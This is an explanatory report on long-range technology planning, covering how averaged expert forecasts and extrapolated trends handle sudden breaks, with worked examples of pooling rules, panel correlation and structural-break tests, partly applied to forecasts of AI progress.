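# Averaged forecasts, historical trends and sudden change in long-range technology planning

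## The planning problem and the basic terms

Long-range technology planning means committing money now to something that will come into use years later, when the technology around it will have changed. Examples include ordering a power plant, building a chip factory and starting a weapons programme. The value of such a project depends largely on how fast some technology improves in the meantime, which nobody knows when the money is committed. Planners mostly rely on either an average of what experts expect or the growth rate of recent years carried forward. Both describe the middle of what might happen. People who plan around artificial intelligence (AI) now use both, through surveys about when machines will outdo people at every task and projections of the computing power behind AI models. It is an open question whether these two inputs leave out sudden changes, faster or slower, that would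 upset today's commitments.

### How long the commitments run

*Lead time* is the time between committing to a decision and having its result in use. The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) reports that the three nuclear reactors connected to grids in 2025 took between 62 months (Zhangzhou 2 in China) and 163 months (Rajasthan 7 in India) to build. Planning and licensing took additional time.

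Planned schedules for chip factories are somewhat shorter. Micron, an American maker of memory chips, announced four factories near Syracuse, New York, in 2022, as eeNews Europe reported. In slides for the project, Micron (2026) expects the first finished wafer in 2030 and a total cost above $100 billion over more than twenty years, with about a fifth of it spent before the end of this decade. Tom's Hardware expects full production only in 2045 and estimates that the whole schedule has slipped by about five years. But Micron claimed in July 2026 to be more than a quarter ahead of its original plan, according to w.media's *Micron begins vertical construction at Clay fab ahead of schedule* (2026). Presumably the two claims refer to different plans.

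American weapons take longer still. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress, and its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major programmes. The 43 that had delivered a first usable capability took 132 months (eleven years) on average, and another 17 expect to take 149 months. The remaining 15 have no date to report or keep it secret. GAO expects the average to rise. It also warns that because programmes fix their requirements years in advance, they risk delivering expensive systems that are already obsolete.

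Even parts that a planner orders from a catalogue can take years to arrive. The International Energy Agency (IEA) surveyed manufacturers and found waits of two to three years for power cables and up to four years for large transformers, almost double the waits in 2021. Lead times also change, and they change most when many buyers want the same parts at once. The IEA estimates that grid bottlenecks could delay around 20% of the data centre capacity that developers plan to build by 2030.

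### Two numbers that planners reach for

Relying on a single expert is cheap but exposes the whole plan to one person's biases. In a panel that meets in person, a forceful member can sway the rest. RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method early in the cold war to avoid this. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes how experts fill in a questionnaire separately and give their reasons, and the organisers then send round an anonymous summary. Everyone may revise their answers, and after several rounds the median becomes the group's forecast. A survey that takes the median answer is a one-round version without the exchange of reasons.

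Averaged expert forecasts appeal to planners because experts can answer questions about things that have never happened and for which no data exist. The experts' individual errors also partly cancel, and the textbook *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) treats it as established that combined forecasts do better than single ones. The method of combining them matters a good deal. Planners also have a less scientific reason to use a panel, because they can point to it if a project fails. But the National Research Council reports an objection from some researchers that the pressure towards a representative group opinion suppresses valuable information. If only three of thirty experts see a sudden change coming, their forecasts will hardly affect the median.

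A historical growth rate can be calculated from past measurements, without a panel of experts. Extending it into the future is called trend extrapolation, which Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describe as simple but powerful and probably the most widely used statistical technique in forecasting. They count Moore's law, the steady multiplication of the number of transistors on a chip, among the trends that have stayed regular over the long term. It held so well that the American semiconductor industry wrote it into its official roadmap. Chip firms were then partly planning to meet it, which may have helped to keep it true. Anyone can check an extrapolation, unlike an expert's hunch, but it assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue to do so. The National Research Council warns that old data become a poor guide when those drivers change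 substantially.

### The vocabulary

A *forecast horizon* is how far ahead a forecast looks. It has to reach at least to the end of the lead time and usually well past it, because a factory that opens in 2030 must earn its keep through the 2030s and beyond. (METR, a research group that tests AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is a different thing altogether: the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate.)

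A *point forecast* gives one value, such as "demand will double by 2035". A *prediction interval* gives a range and the probability that the true value lies inside it, and a *probability distribution* spreads the chances over all the possible values. For forecasting when an event will happen, the most convenient form is a *cumulative distribution*, a curve that gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. The curve starts low and rises over time, and it never falls. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an old survey, gives two points on such a curve. Its median respondent saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

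Planners need the curve because it shows the chance of the event by the date that matters to them. Two forecasters may both put the 50% mark at 2045, while one gives the event a 5% chance by 2035 and the other gives it 30%. Their point forecasts are identical. But a company whose plant will open in 2035, and which the event would ruin, can probably accept a 5% risk, while a 30% risk is a reason to build something else.

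*Doubling time* is how long a quantity growing exponentially takes to double. It equals the time between two measurements multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the natural logarithm of the growth factor between them. Small differences in doubling time can produce large differences in long-range forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave its revenue as $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, in figures that The Decoder collected. Tenfold annual growth means a doubling time of 3.6 months and fivefold growth means 5.2 months, a difference of under seven weeks. After two years, $10 billion would grow to $1 trillion at the faster rate and $250 billion at the slower one.

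A *superforecaster* is a person with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Those records are based mostly on questions that resolved within about a year, so they are not enough on their own to show that superforecasters are accurate over ten or twenty years.

### Jumps, bends and surprises

People use "sudden change" to mean at least three different things, which this table illustrates. On an ordinary chart, a quantity that doubles every year looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, it is a straight line. The top row of the table shows such a line, and the other rows depart from it after year 2.

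| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Jump in level in year 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Doubling every six months after year 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Doubling every two years after year 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5.7 | 8 | 11.3 | 16 |

In a jump in level, the line suddenly shifts up and continues parallel to its old path. Here it reaches 32 in year 3 instead of year 5, so the jump is worth two years of progress, and the line stays two years ahead of the old trend. A *discontinuity* is a jump worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, and two years would be a modest case. Jumps can also go down, as when a war or an export ban might remove half of an industry's capacity without changing its growth rate.

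A change in growth rate bends the line without a jump, and the gap from the old trend keeps widening. The faster series is one year ahead of schedule in year 3, two years ahead in year 4 and four years ahead in year 6. The slower series still seems close to the old trend in year 3, but by year 6 it has only reached the level the old trend reached in year 4. Jumps and bends are both *trend breaks*, meaning lasting departures from a past trend, so a single odd measurement does not count.

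In year 4, the series that jumped and the series that sped up both stand at 64, but two years later they differ by a factor of four. Someone who had only the year 4 figure and the old trend could see that something had happened, but not whether the series had jumped or sped up. A planner with an eight-year lead time who has to sign in year 4 is in this position.

The remaining case is an event that surprises people even though the trend has continued unchanged. Suppose a machine becomes worth buying only when the quantity in the top row passes 50. Nobody buys it for five years, and then many people buy it in the sixth. This looks like a revolution to the customers, but the slope of the trend on the logarithmic chart has not changed.

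In chess, for example, the world champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in a match in 1996 and lost to it in 1997. The reversal looks abrupt from the match results alone. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, had plotted the Elo ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line to predict that a program would pass Kasparov in 1997. Elo is the standard measure of playing strength, and it already works like a logarithmic scale because equal steps on it multiply the expected odds of winning by equal amounts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this success an exception among AI forecasts, most of which have done poorly, and suggest that the others may have failed because they aimed at something much vaguer than a chess rating.

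The distinction matters because the two cases call for different remedies. Trend extrapolation works well for surprises like the one in chess, provided that somebody has found out where the threshold lies. It fails at a real break because it assumes that the trend will continue. Anyone who counts every startling event as a break will conclude that trends break far more often than they do.

### Accurate on average, or useful for the decision

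Imagine ten planning decisions, and score each forecast by how many doublings it was off. One method always predicts that the trend will continue. It is exactly right nine times, and the tenth time it misses by ten doublings, for an average error of one. A rival method is sloppier and misses by 1.5 doublings every single time, including the tenth. By the usual score the first method wins. But suppose the planner would only have acted differently if the quantity were heading five or more doublings above trend. Then the first method never gave a useful warning, and the second gave one exactly when it mattered and no false alarms. (With false alarms every other year, it would soon have lost its audience.)

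Whether a method is accurate on average and whether it warns of the cases that would change the decision are separate questions. A similar distinction applies in everyday forecasting. Competitions usually score entrants on their average error across all horizons, but *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) points out that the total error over the lead time matters more for restocking a shop. The National Research Council calls a forecast successful if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. This standard is sensible but very hard to apply, because nobody can observe how the decisions would have turned out without the forecast.

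Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that the underlying technology had advanced over the previous three years about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". This is his own assessment, but if it is right, his record is very good. In the same conversation, he explained why he would not buy computing power on the assumption that Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold. "If I'm just off by a year in that rate of growth", he said, the company goes bankrupt (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He prefers to buy less and risk turning customers away. He does not contradict himself, since technology and revenue are different series. But a forecast accurate to within a year or two is not accurate enough for a purchase that would bankrupt the company if the forecast were off by one year.

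Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude from this sort of problem that planners should stop optimising around point estimates and prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, as defence ministries do for wars they think unlikely. Language models largely drafted their RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and human researchers checked it. The study also recommends *signposts*, observations chosen in advance that trigger a change of plan, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. The advice is reasonable, but planners still need probabilities. There are always more plausible scenarios than money to prepare for them, so planners have to judge which ones are likely enough to justify the spending.

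### What kinds of evidence there are

Statistical theory can prove how averaging or extrapolation affects errors under stated assumptions, but checking whether a given panel of experts meets those assumptions requires track records. Retrospective studies compare old forecasts of other technologies with what happened. They are the most direct test available for long horizons, although they cover only forecasts written clearly enough to check. Long historical series of technical performance give a rough frequency of trend breaks, which depends on which technologies the researchers chose and how large a departure had to be to count as a break.

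The record on AI itself is thinner. Surveys show what experts believe and how widely they disagree, but not whether they are right. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasts of nearer milestones do get scored, over months or a few years, so they test judgment about AI at horizons shorter than most lead times. Measurements of computing power and model capabilities over time may reveal a bend in the trend, usually some time after it began. Planning cases are the most relevant to planners because they record what a company or government did with its forecast and what that cost. However, each describes a single example, and people are more likely to write up the ones that went wrong.

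## Theory: what averaging forecasts can and cannot correct

When several people forecast the date of the same event, some guess too early and others too late, and averaging their forecasts cancels part of these errors. Averaging does not remove errors that everyone makes in the same direction. This matters to planners because a whole panel can easily share the belief that a trend will continue.

### How errors cancel

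Call the forecasts f₁ to fₙ, their average m and the outcome y. Each forecaster's error splits into a distance from the average and the average's own error: fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − m) + (m − y). Square both sides and take the mean over all forecasters. The cross term vanishes because distances from an average always sum to zero, which leaves

(m − y)² = mean of (fᵢ − y)² − mean of (fᵢ − m)².

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for both good and bad forecasters.

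Suppose three experts expect a technology to arrive in 2035, 2050 and 2080 respectively, and it arrives in 2040. Their errors of 5, 10 and 40 years have squares of 25, 100 and 1,600, with a mean of 575. Their average forecast is 2055. The three forecasts lie 20, 5 and 25 years away from it, so the spread is (400 + 25 + 625)/3 = 350. Subtracting 350 from 575 gives 225, the square of the average forecast's 15-year error.

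Two of the three experts still beat the average. The identity only guarantees that the average's squared error is no larger than the mean of the experts' squared errors, which one terrible forecast raises here. A planner who doesn't know which experts are more accurate should prefer the average to a randomly chosen expert, but a planner with good reason to trust the expert who said 2035 should have used that forecast alone.

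Much of the gain from averaging comes from having forecasts on both sides of the outcome. If the experts say 2050, 2060 and 2070 and the technology arrives in 2035, the average forecast is 25 years late, and the individual errors of 15, 25 and 35 years also average 25. The identity still gives a small gain in squared error (625 against 692), but only because squaring gives the largest error so much weight. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, notes that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth in practice, since forecasters tend to use similar methods and overlapping information. The field's founding anecdote involved an easier task, because the guessers were judging an ox that already existed. In 1906 Francis Galton looked at 787 guesses of the ox's weight at a competition and found that the middle one was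 within nine pounds of the correct figure.

### Why more experts soon stop helping

How many experts a panel needs depends on how their errors relate to each other. Suppose that each expert's error varies around zero with variance s², and that any two experts' errors have correlation r. The sum of n errors then has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

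Each expert's error behaves like the sum of a shared part, with variance rs², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging n forecasts divides the private variance by n and leaves the shared variance unchanged. This table gives the typical error (standard deviation) of the average when a single expert's typical error is ten years.

| Experts | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
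| 1 | 10.0 years | 10.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

With r = 0.3, averaging ten experts' forecasts reduces the error from 10 years to about 6, and adding ninety more experts reduces it by only another half year. Even an infinitely large panel would be only as accurate as 1/0.3, or about three and a third, independent experts.

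Recruiting people who think differently therefore helps more than recruiting more people. Wang and colleagues recommend mixing types of model and sources of information. Zellner, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, cite an old judgment that dependence between experts, caused by common sources and a common education, is among the biggest obstacles to combining their forecasts. They also describe how competition can reduce this dependence. Forecasters who compete to be the most accurate have a reason to exaggerate whatever they alone know, which makes their individual reports less honest but also less correlated, and so improves the average.

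A planner cannot tell from a single survey how large r is, because the experts' answers differ from each other only through the private parts of their errors. In the example with r = 0.3, the answers scatter with a standard deviation of about 8.4 years whatever the shared error is. A planner who treated a hundred such answers as independent would divide 8.4 by √100 and conclude that the average is good to within about ten months, but the true figure is five and a half years. Estimating the shared part requires a record of how the same kind of panel erred on many past questions.

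"The trend continues" is an assumption of this kind. Experts who all extend the same growth curve will disagree about where the curve stands today and what level the technology needs to reach, and averaging corrects those errors. If the growth rate then changes, they all miss in the same direction. The formula understates this error because it assumes that errors centre on zero. A bias of b years shared by the whole panel adds b² to the expected squared error, whatever the panel's size.

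### Why equal weights are hard to beat

If some experts are better than others, weighting them equally seems wasteful. In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out the weights that minimise the error variance when two unbiased forecasts are combined. If two experts have typical errors of 10 and 20 years, and those errors are uncorrelated, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, 80% and 20%. The combination then has a typical error of 8.9 years. Equal weights give 11.2 years, which is worse than using the better expert alone.

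That calculation requires knowing how good each expert is, and for ten experts it takes ten variances and 45 covariances. Estimating these from a short record produces weights that are mostly noise. In the large studies that Wang and colleagues review, weights that ignored the correlations did better than weights that included them, and the plain average often beat both. Clemen asked in a 1989 review why the simple average is so robust, and the question later became known as the "forecast combination puzzle". The simple average beat the individual methods in an early forecasting competition on 1,001 data series. In a much later competition with 100,000 series, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly data.

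Estimation error is the usual explanation, and it is most convincing when ideal weights would have improved the forecast only slightly. When all experts are equally accurate and equally correlated, as in the table above, equal weights are optimal. Changes in the underlying process also hurt elaborate weights more than simple ones, because an expert's record from before the change may be a poor guide to their later accuracy. The next section discusses whether combining forecasts protects against breaks more generally.

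These contests mostly scored many forecasts over fairly short horizons. A planner asking about 2035 usually has no scored record from which to estimate weights, so equal weights are partly a default choice.

### Ten experts and four rules

If the experts give probabilities instead of each naming a date, their forecasts can be averaged in more than one way, and the choice of method can matter more than the choice of experts. Suppose ten experts estimate the probability that some event happens by 2035. Three expect a trend break and give the event a 90% chance, with a median date of 2032. The other seven expect the trend to continue and give it a 2% chance, with a median date of 2060.

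The *linear pool* is the mean of the probabilities, (3 × 90% + 7 × 2%)/10 = 28.4%. *Median aggregation* takes the middle probability. With ten forecasters, that is the average of the fifth and sixth in order, which both come from the trend camp, so the median is 2%.

The *geometric mean of odds* is calculated by first converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), which are 9 for the break camp and 1/49 for the trend camp. Multiplying all ten experts' odds and taking the tenth root gives odds of 0.127, or a probability of 11.3%. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, finds it most natural to view this as an ordinary average of the experts' log-odds. On that scale, the step from 1% to 0.1% is about as large as the step from 10% to 1%. Many forecasters then *extremize* the result by multiplying the averaged log-odds by a factor above 1, which pushes the probability away from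 50%. A factor of 2 turns 11.3% into 1.6%, which is lower than any of the ten experts' forecasts.

*Quantile averaging* averages dates instead of probabilities. It averages the experts' 10% dates, then their 50% dates, and so on. The average median date is (3 × 2032 + 7 × 2060)/10, or about 2052. Neither camp expects the event then. The break camp gives at most a 10% chance to any date after 2035, and the trend camp's best guess is 2060. Calculating a probability for 2035 with this rule requires the experts' whole curves. If both camps have bell-shaped curves that fit the numbers above, the probability is 3.6%.

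The next table shows the pooled probability by 2035 as more of the ten experts join the break camp.

| Rule | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 10.8% | 28.4% | 46.0% | 54.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% | 11.3% | 30.0% | 44.1% |
| The same, extremized by 2 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 15.5% | 38.3% |
| Median | 2.0% | 2.0% | 46.0% | 90.0% |
| Quantile averaging (bell curves) | 2.4% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 9.6% |

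The median's 2% and the linear pool's 28% come from the same experts, but the difference could affect whether a company builds a plant that would open in 2035.

### What the probabilities stand for

Each of these rules is correct only under certain conditions, which Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out in *Every pooling rule has its world*. Averaging probabilities is right when exactly one of several alternative accounts applies and nobody knows which. Multiplying odds is right when the experts started from the same prior probability and each brought independent evidence. Averaging log-odds is right when the experts are all repeating the same evidence.

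*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, gives an example in which two experts both say 25%. If each started at 50% and found independent evidence against the event, combining their evidence should lower the probability to 10%. If each started at 10% and found independent evidence for the event, the combined probability should be 50%. A formula that uses only the experts' reports can't get both cases right, because the reports are the same in each.

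Scoring forecasts only by whether they landed on the right side of 50% can fail to distinguish between methods of combining them. Tammet and colleagues consider reports of 30% and 80%. Averaging the probabilities gives 55%, taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 57%, and multiplying the odds gives 63%. All three results are above 50%, so this test would score them the same.

### The linear pool

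A panel split over whether a trend will break resembles a choice between alternative accounts, since the break camp either has understood something the others have missed or has not. Averaging probabilities fits that situation. But the result of 28.4% also uses the share of experts in the break camp as the probability that the camp is right. That share, three out of ten, might reflect who answered the invitation. A planner who gave the break camp only a 10% chance of being right would compute 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 2% = 10.8%, and one who gave it a 50% chance would get 46%.

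The pool is also often too cautious. Its variance equals the mean of the experts' variances plus the variance of their central estimates, so disagreement always widens it. In the ten-expert example with bell curves, the gap between the camps accounts for about 60% of the pool's variance. An expert is *calibrated* if events to which the expert gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that the linear pool may be uncalibrated even when every expert is calibrated, and that it tends towards underconfidence as the experts' views diverge. This is because, as in the 25% example, experts with different evidence may jointly justify a probability more extreme than any of them gives, while an average always stays within the range of its inputs.

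If the experts are overconfident, however, the extra width brings the pool closer to the truth. Real experts are often overconfident, which may explain why the linear pool does so well in practice. But pooling does not correct overconfidence in experts who agree with each other, and a panel that shares a belief in the trend could easily have this problem.

The linear pool is the least likely of the four rules to lose a minority warning, but the warning can still be lost when somebody summarises the result. With bell-shaped curves, the pooled distribution in the example has one hump around 2032 and another around 2060, so a report that gave only the median, about 2053, would leave out the break.

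A single unfounded forecast can badly distort the linear pool. In a reply to the essay, a reader imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who says one in ten. The pool gives about one in a hundred, which makes tickets seem well worth buying. A further reply uses the same numbers for a case in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus whose genome contains a certain sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million, while the tenth says one in ten, having looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the Covid virus. When a minority forecasts a break from the trend, planners have to find out which case they are in, and they can do so only by asking the minority for its reasons.

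### The median

The median is appealing because careless answers cannot move it far. If the three break-camp experts had said 10% or 99.99% instead of 90%, the median would still be 2%. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that, under certain conditions, taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median date for each percentile. It also finds that the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated.

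Those conditions are favourable, and they rule out the shared error that matters most here. For single dates, research has not settled whether the mean or the median is more accurate. For breaks, the table shows that the median does not reflect the break until half the panel expects it, and that two panellists changing their minds can then move it from 2% to 90%. A planner who followed only the median over several annual surveys would see no change for years and then a sudden jump, even if opinion had been shifting steadily.

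### Pooling odds, and extremizing

The case for averaging log-odds is that very high and very low probabilities usually take effort to justify. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, interpret the rule as averaging the experts' evidence. They also match pooling rules to scoring rules, and *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) explains that the geometric mean corresponds to the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily. The same paper cites tests on real forecasts in which the rule performed very well. A simulation in one of the replies to the essay suggests why. Its experts all watch the same slowly unfolding process but stop watching at different times. Those who watch longest know the most and tend to give the most extreme forecasts, so a rule that gives more weight to extreme forecasts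 does better.

Sometimes, however, an extreme answer is just careless. Suppose the ten experts also give probabilities for 2045, and the trend camp says 11%. If the break camp says 95%, the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds both give 36%. If the break camp says 99.9%, the linear pool rises to 38% and the geometric mean to 65%. Hardly anyone can tell a 95% belief from a 99.9% belief about an event two decades away, so the planner would be acting on a difference that may only reflect how people round their answers. Similarly, one expert who says "practically zero" can pull the geometric mean down even when everyone else is seriously concerned about a break.

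The essay's main objection is that the rule can make probabilities inconsistent. Suppose three experts each give 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to each of the others. Pooling the odds separately for each outcome gives each one 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100% even though one of them has to happen. Neyman's version for several outcomes rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%, but the result then depends on how the organisers divided up the question. For example, applying the rule to the ten experts' probabilities that the event happens by 2035 gives 11.3%, while applying it to their full bell curves gives 57.5%. The second figure is higher because the break camp's near-zero probabilities for the 2050s rule out most of the range in which the trend camp expected the event. The linear pool gives 28.4% with either method.

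Extremizing has both theoretical and empirical support, although the correction looks arbitrary. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää and colleagues, 2015) studies a close relative of the log-odds average. It proves that, when forecasters hold different information, pushing this related average slightly towards the extremes is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. Tammet and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which extremizing improved the scores. Later work disputes that extremizing is always appropriate for forecasts of yes-or-no events.

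The usual extremizing formula pushes the average away from 50%, but independent evidence should push it away from whatever probability the experts began with, as the two cases of 25% showed. The difference matters a lot for rare events. Suppose that, before anyone studied the matter, a break by 2035 had a 5% chance. The panel's 11.3% is then a reason for more concern. Doubling its distance from 5% on the log-odds scale gives about 23%, while doubling its distance from 50% gave 1.6%. Applying the usual formula mechanically would therefore lower the forecast even though the evidence has begun to point to a break.

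### Averaging dates

When the experts' forecasts are plotted as cumulative curves, the linear pool averages them vertically and quantile averaging averages them horizontally. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates the difference with two bell curves centred on 1 and 3. Averaging their probabilities produces a curve with two humps, whereas averaging their quantiles produces a single hump between them.

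A combined forecast with a single peak can be better than one with several. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles give the same mean, and that averaging quantiles always gives the narrower distribution. Averaging quantiles also outperformed averaging probabilities (the linear pool) on American economists' forecasts of growth and inflation.

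*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Cooke used 49 studies in which 530 experts had estimated quantities from their own fields, including 580 whose true values the researchers knew. He tested whether the true values fell within the combined ranges as often as they should. Quantile averages failed the test (at the usual 5% level) in 28 of the 49 studies, and equally weighted linear pools failed in 2. Cooke is known for a third approach, weighting experts by their past performance, but that gives him no obvious stake in how the other two compare.

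A likely explanation is that, as his mathematics shows, the width of a quantile average does not depend on how far apart the experts are. If the trend camp moved its entire curve forty years later, the combined curve would shift by 28 years and become no wider. Economists forecasting inflation probably agree closely enough that this matters little. Experts often disagree widely on unfamiliar technical questions, and long-range technology forecasts are more like those than like inflation forecasts. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise, averaging at an angle between vertical and horizontal, which would keep some of the disagreement visible.

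Quantile averaging is the worst of the four rules when a panel is divided over whether a break will happen. Even if six of ten experts give a 90% chance by 2035, the combined forecast gives under 10%, because each additional expert who expects a break mostly shifts the peak of the combined curve a few years earlier. The result is a forecast of moderately fast change that nobody on the panel predicted, and a plan built around 2052 would be twenty years late if the experts who expect a break are right.

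## Theory: extrapolating a trend that may have changed

If the whole panel mistakenly believes in a trend, averaging their forecasts cannot correct the error, so a planner also needs to know how far to trust the trend. Most of the theory deals with the trade-off between using a long record, which gives a precise estimate of a growth rate that may be out of date, and a short one, which gives a noisy estimate of the current rate.

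### The error when the trend holds

A standard model for exponential growth is the *random walk with drift*. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, apply it to the costs of technologies. Each year the logarithm of the quantity changes by a constant growth rate plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Let s be the standard deviation of the shocks. A forecaster takes the average of the last m yearly changes as the growth rate and extends it t years from the latest value. The forecast error then has variance

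s²(t + t²/m).

The term t comes from future shocks. Each coming year adds an independent shock with variance s², which no amount of past data can reduce. The term t²/m comes from estimating the growth rate. An average of m changes has variance s²/m, and projecting it t years ahead multiplies its error by t and therefore its variance by t². The two terms are equal when t equals m, and the estimation term is larger when t exceeds m.

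With s = 0.3 on the natural logarithmic scale, a typical error multiplies or divides the forecast by these factors:

| Years ahead | 4 years of data | 16 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 27 | 7.5 |

The value of 0.3 is realistic for computer hardware, since Farmer and Lafond estimate 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM memory chips. For solar panels they estimate only 0.15.

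The average of m yearly changes depends only on the first and last values, because everything in between cancels. A forecaster can therefore change the estimated growth rate considerably by choosing a different starting year. The formula also assumes that s is known. If s must be estimated from the same m changes, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated s², rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 3 when m = 4. Good years also tend to follow good years, and Farmer and Lafond found that ignoring this understated squared errors by about half.

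### How much of the past to use

Suppose the growth rate changed by d at some point, with k yearly changes on record before the break and m after it. Using only the recent data gives an unbiased forecast with the error variance above. Using all the data reduces the estimation error but mixes in the old growth rate, which makes the estimated rate wrong by d × k/(m + k) on average. Over t years this adds a bias of

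t × d × k/(m + k).

The table gives the mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) for a forecast ten years ahead, with twelve years of data before the break, four years after it and s = 0.3.

| Change in growth rate (d) | All 16 years | Last 4 years | Average of the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.17 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 10.5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

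A change of 0.4 is large enough to turn a quantity that doubles every two years into one that doubles every eleven months. Forecasts from all the data would then typically be wrong by a factor of 25, and forecasts from only the last four years by a factor of 6. A change of 0.1 shortens the doubling time from two years to about eighteen months. In that case the forecaster does better to use all the data, even knowing exactly when the trend changed, because the old data follow only a slightly different trend and there are three times as many of them.

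The two methods have equal mean squared error near d = 0.17. In general, this happens when d equals s√(1/m + 1/k), the standard error of the estimated change in growth rate. This threshold does not depend on the forecast horizon t, because bias and estimation error both grow in proportion to t. But the choice of method matters more at longer horizons. With d = 0.4, using only recent data cuts the mean squared error by about 40% one year ahead and 70% ten years ahead, where future shocks make up less of the total.

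Averaging the two forecasts is the best of the three options when the change d is between 0.1 and 0.3, and it is never the worst, by the same identity as for panels of experts. So a planner who doesn't know whether d is 0.1 or 0.4 has a good reason to average.

Unlike a change in growth rate, a jump in level calls for a longer window. Suppose a technology jumps by a factor of four, or two doublings, sometime in the last four years and then continues at its old rate. The short window spreads those doublings over four years, which adds half a doubling a year to the projected growth rate and makes the ten-year forecast 32 times too high. With the sixteen-year window, the forecast is only 2.4 times too high. Soon after a break, a jump can look the same as a change in growth rate, so the forecaster doesn't know which window is safer.

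### How break tests work, and why they are late

Gregory Chow's 1960 test applies when the date of the suspected break is known in advance. The forecaster fits one growth rate to the whole series, then separate rates before and after the date. Two rates always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether the squared errors shrink by more than chance would explain. In the example above, this means comparing the estimated change in growth with its standard error. A change of at least about two standard errors counts as significant at the usual 5% level.

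The date of a break is usually unknown. Picking the year in which the line on a chart seems to bend, then applying Chow's test there, exaggerates the evidence, because the analyst has already searched every year for the one where random shocks look most like a break. If ten independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would raise a false alarm 40% of the time. Tests of neighbouring years share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Choosing the year this way also tends to make the break look larger than it is. Hansen (2012) opens the lecture slides *Structural Breaks* by asking the audience to guess from charts whether a series has a break, and when.

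In 1993 Donald Andrews published a remedy in which the forecaster calculates the test statistic for every candidate date, takes the largest and compares it with a higher threshold that allows for the search. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks in 1998. Claims that AI progress has recently sped up, discussed in a later section, need the same allowance if somebody chose the date of the speed-up after seeing the data.

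These tests need observations on both sides of each candidate break date, so researchers commonly exclude dates in the first and last 15% of the series. In a twenty-year annual series, the tests therefore cannot find a break in the last three years. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) conclude in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* that such tests cannot detect very recent breaks in real time.

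Even without this exclusion, a few observations are rarely enough to tell whether the trend has changed. In the example with d = 0.4, if the forecaster knows both s and the date of the break, the change has only a 25% chance of being significant after one year, 41% after two, 64% after four and 83% after eight. A change of 0.1 would have only an 11% chance after eight years. All these chances are lower if the forecaster has to search for the date. A planner who keeps to the old trend until a test is significant will therefore often keep to it for years after a large break.

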